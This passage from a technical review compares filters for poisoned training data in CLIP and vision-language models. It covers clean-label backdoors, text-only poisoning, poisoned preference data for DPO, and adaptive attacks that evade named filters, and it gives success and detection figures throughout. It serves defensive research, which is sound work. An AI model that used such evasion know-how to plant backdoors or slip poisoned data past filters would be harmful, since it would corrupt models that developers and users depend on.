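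$$\lVert\bar g_z\rVert^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

If 100 gradients of length 1 all point the same way, their average has length 1. If they are at right angles to one another, the average has length 0.1, and if half of them point opposite to the rest, it is zero. I(z) can be large only if this average is large enough. The gradients of the poisoned examples point in similar directions when the examples' inputs to the layer are similar and they push its output in the same direction.

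The inequality follows from its premises, but one premise is nearly the same as the conclusion. Since R includes every effect outside the shared patterns, assuming that |R| is less than κ already rules out an attack that works without those patterns. First-order approximations are also most accurate for small changes, and a successful backdoor can be a large change.

The rest of the argument is an empirical prediction. The formula uses the final model's inputs and gradients, but that model doesn't exist yet when TraceGuard scores the data with a public CLIP. Pairs that push the final model in one direction may not have unusual neighbours in the public model's embeddings. Li and colleagues say their derivation doesn't guarantee a separation between poisoned and clean pairs. A surrogate trained on the poisoned data would probably be a closer substitute for the final model, but TraceGuard avoids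 this extra training.

To test the prediction, they weakened five attacks while keeping the poison rate fixed. The stronger an attack was, the more its examples differed from clean ones on TraceGuard's features. This supports a link between an attack's strength and the traces it leaves, at least for these attacks. Image-caption similarity never caught more than 13% of the poison at a 5% false positive rate, but each of TraceGuard's features on its own also missed most of the poison from BadCLIP.

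The argument doesn't resolve Khaddaj and colleagues' objection. Pictures of tennis balls also share a pattern and push training in one direction, which is how a model learns any concept. Li and colleagues accept that natural repetition can produce the same values as poison. TraceGuard therefore also relies on the assumption that a malicious pattern is rarer in the dataset than a natural one, or fits the surrounding images and captions less well.

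### Suspicious pairs and harmful pairs

Even a surrogate that represents the poison may score it by a property unrelated to the damage it does. Li and colleagues point out that the similarity or local density of a single pair does not limit the combined effect of a group of pairs. A hundred pairs with true captions and ordinary embeddings could all push the final model towards the same error.

Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of strength avoids this problem in principle because it is defined by the effect on trained models. But their 5% setting shows that it can be hard to attribute effects to individual examples. Removing any one of the 1,250 poisoned pictures would have changed nothing, so each looked harmless, although together they controlled the model.

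The harm also depends on the final model. In Manoj and Blum's terms, a larger model may have the capacity to learn a trigger that a small surrogate can't, and Carlini and Terzis found larger CLIP models easier to backdoor. A surrogate's limited capacity can help a similarity filter, which works better if the surrogate hasn't learned the trigger, but it can be a problem for SLOF, which works only if the surrogate has learned it.

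## How filtering performs when poisons are subtle

In most of the tests so far, poisoned pairs differed from clean ones in an obvious way, such as a plainly false caption in stock wording or the same trigger on hundreds of pictures. A subtle attack can make this difference small in at least five ways, each of which weakens different scores.

### What makes poison subtle

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned image keeps its true caption. For example, a photo of bananas might have a small checkerboard added as the trigger but still be captioned as bananas. Image-caption similarity then gives almost no sign of the poison, whichever model computes it. Comparing single words with parts of the picture, as OTCCLIP does, shouldn't help either, because every word matches something in the picture. CGD, which compares two models' predictions, has the same problem. SLOF, which looks for isolated images,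 can still work if the surrogate has learned the trigger.

The caption can also be false but close to the truth. Suppose a public CLIP gives a deer photo a similarity of 0.30 with "a deer", 0.27 with "an elk" and 0.14 with "a cat" (invented numbers). A filter that deletes pairs below 0.20 removes the cat caption but keeps the elk caption. TraceGuard's Neighbour Support also weakens, because a caption about elk resembles the captions of nearby deer photos. Such near misses can still be dangerous, for instance if a model classifies a red traffic light as green, but there is little direct evidence on how well filters detect them. Huang and colleagues used "banana" as the target of all their attacks. Chen and colleagues also tried "volcano" and measured AUCs of at least 99.3% for CASCADE, but few photos on the web look much like a banana or a volcano.

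Poisoned images may also share no trigger. SLOF and DAO work because a common trigger moves the images to a region of their own. ISSBA, a backdoor that gives every image a different trigger pattern, should make that region less distinct. When Chen and colleagues tested it, DAO had to remove 8.1% of the clean pairs to catch all the poison, compared with 2.1% for the patch. Some of the DAO figures contradict each other, so the gap may not be exact. CASCADE, which relies on captions, removed 3.7% for ISSBA and 3.5% for the patch. ISSBA was also the weaker attack, succeeding 50% of the time without a defence, while the patch always succeeded.

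Filters that rely on repetition work less well when the poisoned captions vary. CASCADE's second stage assumes that poisoned captions resemble one another, and two of TraceGuard's six features depend on phrases in the text. That stage and those two features detect little if an attacker's captions differ from each other as much as ordinary captions do.

Lastly, filters that need the poison to form a group can struggle when there are very few poisoned pairs. CASCADE's AUC on BadCLIP fell from 99.3% at a poison rate of 2% to 93.6% at 0.5%, and TraceGuard missed BadCLIP++ at every nonzero rate tested below 5%. SLOF, by contrast, tends to work better when poisoned pairs are rarer.

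### When the caption is true

Huang and colleagues used the same checkerboard with both false and true captions, so their results best show what a true caption changes. The table shows AUCs for Conceptual Captions. The poison rate was 0.07% for the true captions. For the false ones, it was 0.01% with ResNet-50 and 0.1% with the ViT.

| Score | ResNet-50, false captions | ResNet-50, true captions | ViT, false captions | ViT, true captions |
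|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOF | 99.9% | 97.1% | 96.4% | 71.5% |
| DAO | 99.9% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 70.8% |
| k-distance | 99.8% | 96.8% | 98.5% | 69.2% |
| Isolation forest | 99.7% | 94.0% | 88.4% | 54.7% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 97.2% | 48.7% | 8.4% | 50.3% |
| SafeCLIP's early ranking | 83.4% | 46.9% | 85.9% | 44.2% |
| Low loss early in training | 27.9% | 63.5% | 29.2% | 57.8% |
| *Attack success* | *100%* | *95.0%* | *99.8%* | *19.0%* |

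With ResNet-50, SLOF loses less than three points of AUC on clean-label poison, but filtering removes many more clean pairs. Catching 95% of this poison with DAO, which performs almost identically to SLOF here, means discarding about 264,000 clean pairs, compared with 5,800 for the ordinary patch with SLOF. The 10% cut did stop the attack, so this surrogate still handles clean-label poison.

SafeCLIP's ranking falls slightly below chance with both encoders. The poisoned captions fit their images slightly better than the average clean caption does, which is plausible because many web captions are poor. The early loss changes in the same direction, since pairs with true captions are easy to learn and so have low losses. A rule that treats low loss as suspicious therefore goes from worse than chance to slightly better than chance.

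Cognitive Distillation, which measures how much of an image the model needs to give the same output, drops to chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because unchanged captions vary, whereas stock captions teach the model one strong keyword, much like a class label. This can't be the whole explanation, because their targeted poisoning also used varied captions from the dataset, and Cognitive Distillation detected it with an AUC of 99.99% on ResNet-50. Targeted poisoning repeats one whole picture, which may make it detectable despite the varied text.

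The fall to 71% with the ViT is harder to interpret, because the attack worked on only 19% of test images. Results for two even weaker attacks on the ViT suggest that SLOF didn't miss the poison just because the model had hardly learned it. SLOF had an AUC of 96.6% for the warped image, which succeeded 12.2% of the time, and 94.4% for BLTO, which uses an image generator to make its triggers and succeeded 13.2% of the time.

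Both of those attacks used false captions in stock wording. Training pulls such images towards one narrow group of captions, which may isolate them even if the model never learns to recognise the trigger on new pictures. With true captions, training pulls poisoned banana photos towards ordinary banana captions, where many clean photos already are. An experiment could test the two explanations by adding clean-label poison until the attack works as well on the ViT as on ResNet-50. Weak learning was the main cause of the low AUC if SLOF's AUC then rose to about 97%, but the true captions or the encoder were the main cause if it stayed near 71%.

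The worst case for a developer would be to filter the data with the ViT and then train a ResNet-50 on what remains, because an attack that is weak on the surrogate can still be strong on the final model. The ViT would rank the poison poorly, and the ResNet-50 could learn it well enough for the attack to succeed up to 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested a clean-label backdoor on a pretrained model, with a poison rate of 0.5%. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 83.6% of the time. The AUCs were 56.5% for SafeCLIP, 78.6% for image-caption similarity, 82.7% for DAO and 94.5% for CASCADE. The similarity result is surprisingly high, since true captions should leave its AUC near 50%. According to the paper's general description of its attacks, the poisoned captions come from templates that name the target. "Photo of a banana" describes a picture less fully than its original caption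 would, so this attack may have been less subtle than the one in the table.

If the poisoned captions accurately describe their images, clean pairs with bad captions should fill much of CASCADE's reference set. Chen and colleagues simulated this failure for the other eight attacks, using 40 clean references and 10 poisoned ones. The AUC fell to 92.2% for the patch and 87.5% for BadCLIP. Ten poisoned references were still quite useful, but these attacks all had captions that resembled one another.

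A more extreme case is CBV, a clean-label backdoor for generative models that write answers about images. In tests by Li and colleagues, similarity filtering caught 7.6% of the poison and a density-based detector caught 12.8%, while each removed about 5% of the clean examples. VDC, an earlier filter that uses pretrained vision-language models to find contradictions between image and text, caught 8.0% of the poison but removed 10.6% of the clean examples, so it did worse than removing examples at random. TraceGuard caught 90%. However, the attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time before filtering, so a developer had little to gain from catching it.

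### Poisoned text on ordinary pictures

Text-only poisoning leaves the images unchanged. In their own tests of ToxicTextCLIP, an attack of this kind, Yao and colleagues made CLIP misclassify up to 95.8% of target images. With a trigger in the search text, an image from the attacker's chosen class ranked first in up to 98.7% of searches.

Li and colleagues then ran four filters against it. The last column assumes a total of 900 poisoned pairs.

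| Filter | Poison removed | Clean pairs removed | Poisoned pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-caption similarity | 93.7% | 4.1% | 57 |
| VDC | 93.8% | 31.1% | 56 |
| Image density | 0% | 0% | 900 |
| TraceGuard | 91.3% | 4.1% | 78 |

The simplest filter does well because the poisoned captions, though fluent, describe the attacker's target instead of the image they are paired with. The attack is subtle because its text is varied and well written. This may fool a person who reads only the captions, but it doesn't bring the captions' embeddings close to those of the images.

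The density-based detector removed nothing. It looks for unusual images, but the poisoned pictures were unaltered, so a public encoder did not place them apart from the rest. A surrogate trained on the poisoned data might move those pictures towards their false captions and so isolate them, as happened with targeted poisoning in Huang and colleagues' tests.

Catching more than 90% of the poison was still not enough to stop this attack. Similarity weakened it, but TraceGuard did not. The difference of 21 in the number of poisoned pairs they left behind may explain this, as may variation between training runs.

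The filters ranked differently against the Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack that uses ordinary words as triggers. Similarity filtering missed most of the poison. VDC caught 75% but removed 66% of the clean pairs to do so, while TraceGuard caught all of it and removed 5%. A developer who knows only that an attack is text-based therefore can't tell which filter will work.

### Poisoned preferences

Developers often fine-tune generative models on preference data. Each example has an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) poisons such data by changing the images in ways meant to be too small for a person to notice, while every question, answer and preference stays correct.

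A poisoned example might show a green traffic light, with the correct answer "green" marked as preferred over "red". After training on such examples, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, called the light green in 98.0% of test pictures of red lights. It still answered correctly for 97.2% of the green lights. The poison rate was 2%, or about 250 poisoned examples added to 12,283 clean ones. A similar attack with a poison rate of 5% made the model call red cars blue in 66.5% of cases.

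Jian and Yang tried to find the poisoned images with SLOF, DAO and k-distance, using two public CLIP models with different image encoders. The table gives the share of these images removed, averaged over the tests with cars and traffic lights.

| Score | ViT-B/32, 5% of data removed | ViT-B/32, 10% removed | ViT-L/14, 5% removed | ViT-L/14, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (expected) | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
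| SLOF | 3.5% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| DAO | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| k-distance | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

SLOF beat random removal in only one of the four cases, by three percentage points. The other two scores did far worse than random removal, so the poisoned images must have had unusually close neighbours. This may be because all the poisoned images in a test showed the same subject, and several poisoned examples could come from one picture. Near-copies have a small k-distance. They also tend to have a low local dimension, which would lower DAO's scores and could explain the gap between DAO and SLOF.

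Reversing the k-distance filter to remove the most crowded images wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The poison was almost absent from the most isolated 10% of images, but it could be anywhere in the other 90%. The reversed filter would also delete images of popular subjects.

These tests used public encoders, not a surrogate trained on the data. A public CLIP was not trained on the poisoned preferences, and the image changes were designed to influence a different model. Scoring the images with the fine-tuned model would be closer to surrogate filtering. That might not work either, since the images share no visible trigger, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

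### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can exploit what its score doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE against an attacker who knows the signals both stages use and has access to CLIP's encoders. One version of the attack changes only the images. The other two also vary the captions, either by rewording them or by using independent descriptions of the target.

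| Attack | AUC | Clean pairs lost at full recall | Attack success without a filter | Attack success after CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine ordinary attacks | 98.7% | 5.8% | 80.4% | 0.1% |
| Adapted images | 95.8% | 8.8% | 90.3% | 8.5% |
| Adapted images, reworded captions | 94.8% | 11.0% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
| Adapted images, independent descriptions | 93.9% | 11.4% | 78.7% | 11.0% |

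The paper describes CASCADE as highly effective against all three adapted attacks. That is fair by AUC, but the attack success rate after filtering rose from almost zero to about 10%. The first row is also an average over very different attacks, not a result for the same attack without the adaptation. BadCLIP, which was not designed to evade CASCADE, was harder to detect than any of the adapted attacks, with an AUC of 93.6%, but it succeeded only 0.26% of the time after filtering.

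Detection figures alone therefore don't explain the remaining success, some of which may have nothing to do with missed poison. The attacker adapts the trigger to make images resemble the target in CLIP's embeddings, so it might sometimes fool even a model trained on no poison. Testing a model trained on perfectly filtered data would show how often this happens, but the results for the adapted attacks don't include such a test.

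The attacks also didn't target every part of the filter. Chen and colleagues think CASCADE held up because it relies on a separate captioning network, whose embeddings the attacker hadn't targeted. The test is therefore informative, but it doesn't show how CASCADE performs in the worst case.

Li and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of TraceGuard and trained three models for each condition. When the attacker varied only the text, TraceGuard still caught all the poison from BadCLIP++ and from MP-Nav. After filtering, BadCLIP++ succeeded between 4.2% and 9.0% of the time, and MP-Nav succeeded 0.67% of the time. Most of the BadCLIP++ success rate could be ordinary error, which accounts for about 5.6% in models without its poison.

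When the attacker changed both images and text, the filter's recall on BadCLIP++ fell to 1% in one version. But the attack's success rate without a filter also dropped, from 87.4% to 8.1%, so that version barely worked.

TraceGuard's main failure was against the Text-Guided Backdoor. Varying the text lowered TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised attack success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Without a filter, the original attack succeeded about 34% of the time, so the varied attack was still very roughly half as successful after filtering.

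### Does subtlety weaken an attack?

If hiding the poison always weakened it, a filter would be useful even against attackers who evade it, because their attacks would be weaker. Attack success rates after filtering are the relevant comparison. The numbers below are invented.

| Version of the attack | Success without a filter | Recall of the filter | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 99% | 1% |
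| Moderately subtle | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| Very subtle | 10% | 5% | 9% |

Without a filter, this attack gets weaker as the poisons get subtler. An attacker who expects a filter would still choose the middle version, which is weaker than the obvious one but survives filtering. Testing only the most obvious and the subtlest versions would make the filter look almost unbeatable.

The adapted BadCLIP++ resembles the last row, and the adapted Text-Guided Backdoor is closer to the middle one. CASCADE's three adapted attacks show a milder form of the same trade-off. From the first to the third, success without a filter fell by 11.6 points and success after filtering rose by 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in attack strength to less consistent captions, since an independent description may mention features that cats and dogs share, such as fur.

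Clean-label attacks need more poisoned pairs. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a checkerboard trigger needed seven times as many poisoned pairs with true captions as with false ones.

But an attack can evade one particular score without becoming less effective. MP-Nav succeeded 94% of the time without a filter, and neither similarity nor VDC caught any of its poison. BadCLIP++ succeeded about 90% of the time, and similarity caught 26% of its poison. Avoiding badly matched captions didn't weaken either attack because neither needed them to work. TraceGuard looks instead for patterns that an attack should need, but the Text-Guided Backdoor succeeded after it was adapted, which suggests that some of these patterns are less necessary than Li and colleagues hoped.

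The preference attack is the best evidence against a general trade-off. Jian and Yang compared it with an attack that swaps the better and worse answers, a change that a person could notice.

| False answer the attacker wants | Swapped answers | Altered images, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One public figure named as another | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Red car described as blue | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Red traffic light described as green | 98.5% | 98.0% |

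The subtle version is about as strong. When the changes to the images were random instead of designed, the success rate never exceeded 2.5%. But the attacker needs access to the weights of the model that the developer will fine-tune. When Jian and Yang used images made for Qwen3-VL-2B to poison three other models, the success rate was between 12.5% and 59%. After JPEG compression, the car attack had only limited success even at higher poison rates, although the other two attacks could still succeed.

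There is also no theoretical reason to expect subtle poison to always be weak, as Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate with their example of correctly labelled cats in hats.

A convincing test of the trade-off would fix the dataset, the final model and the number of poisoned pairs, and vary only the subtlety of the attack. At each of several levels of subtlety, it would measure recall and the attack's success rate with and without the filter, over several training runs. It would also need models trained with no poison, because a success rate of 8% means little if clean models reach 6%. TraceGuard's adaptive tests come closest, but they cover few attacks, and the filter scores the data with a public model. For a surrogate trained on the poisoned data, the main evidence is the clean-label results, which compare only true captions with false ones and use a different poison rate for each.

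### The results side by side

The table lists the main results for subtle poisons. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because the groups differ in dataset, poison rate or type of model. Group A comes from Huang and colleagues, B from Chen and colleagues, C to F from Li and colleagues, and G from Jian and Yang. Attack strength is the attack's success rate without a filter, unless the table gives another measure.

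| Group | Poison | Score | AUC or recall | Attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean-label patch, ResNet-50 | SLOF | AUC 97.1% | 95.0% |
| A | Clean-label patch, ResNet-50 | Cognitive Distillation | AUC 48.7% | 95.0% |
| A | Clean-label patch, ResNet-50 | SafeCLIP's early ranking | AUC 46.9% | 95.0% |
| A | Clean-label patch, ViT | SLOF | AUC 71.5% | 19.0% |
| B | Clean-label backdoor | Image-caption similarity | AUC 78.6% | 83.6% |
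| B | Clean-label backdoor | CASCADE | AUC 94.5% | 83.6% |
| B | Adapted images, independent descriptions | CASCADE | AUC 93.9% | 78.7% |
| C | ToxicTextCLIP | Image-caption similarity | Recall 93.7% | 93.1% |
| C | ToxicTextCLIP | TraceGuard | Recall 91.3% | 93.1% |
| D | CBV, clean-label | TraceGuard | Recall 90.0% | 4.4% |
| E | BadCLIP++, original | TraceGuard | Recall 100% | 87.4% |
| E | BadCLIP++, adapted images and text | TraceGuard | Recall 1% | 8.1% |
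| F | Text-Guided Backdoor, original | TraceGuard | Recall 100% | 1.6% after filtering |
| F | Text-Guided Backdoor, adapted text | TraceGuard | Recall 12.7% | 16.5% after filtering |
| G | Poisoned preferences | SLOF with a public CLIP | Recall 3.5% to 4.9% with 5% of the data removed | 66.5% (cars), 98.0% (traffic lights, at a lower poison rate) |
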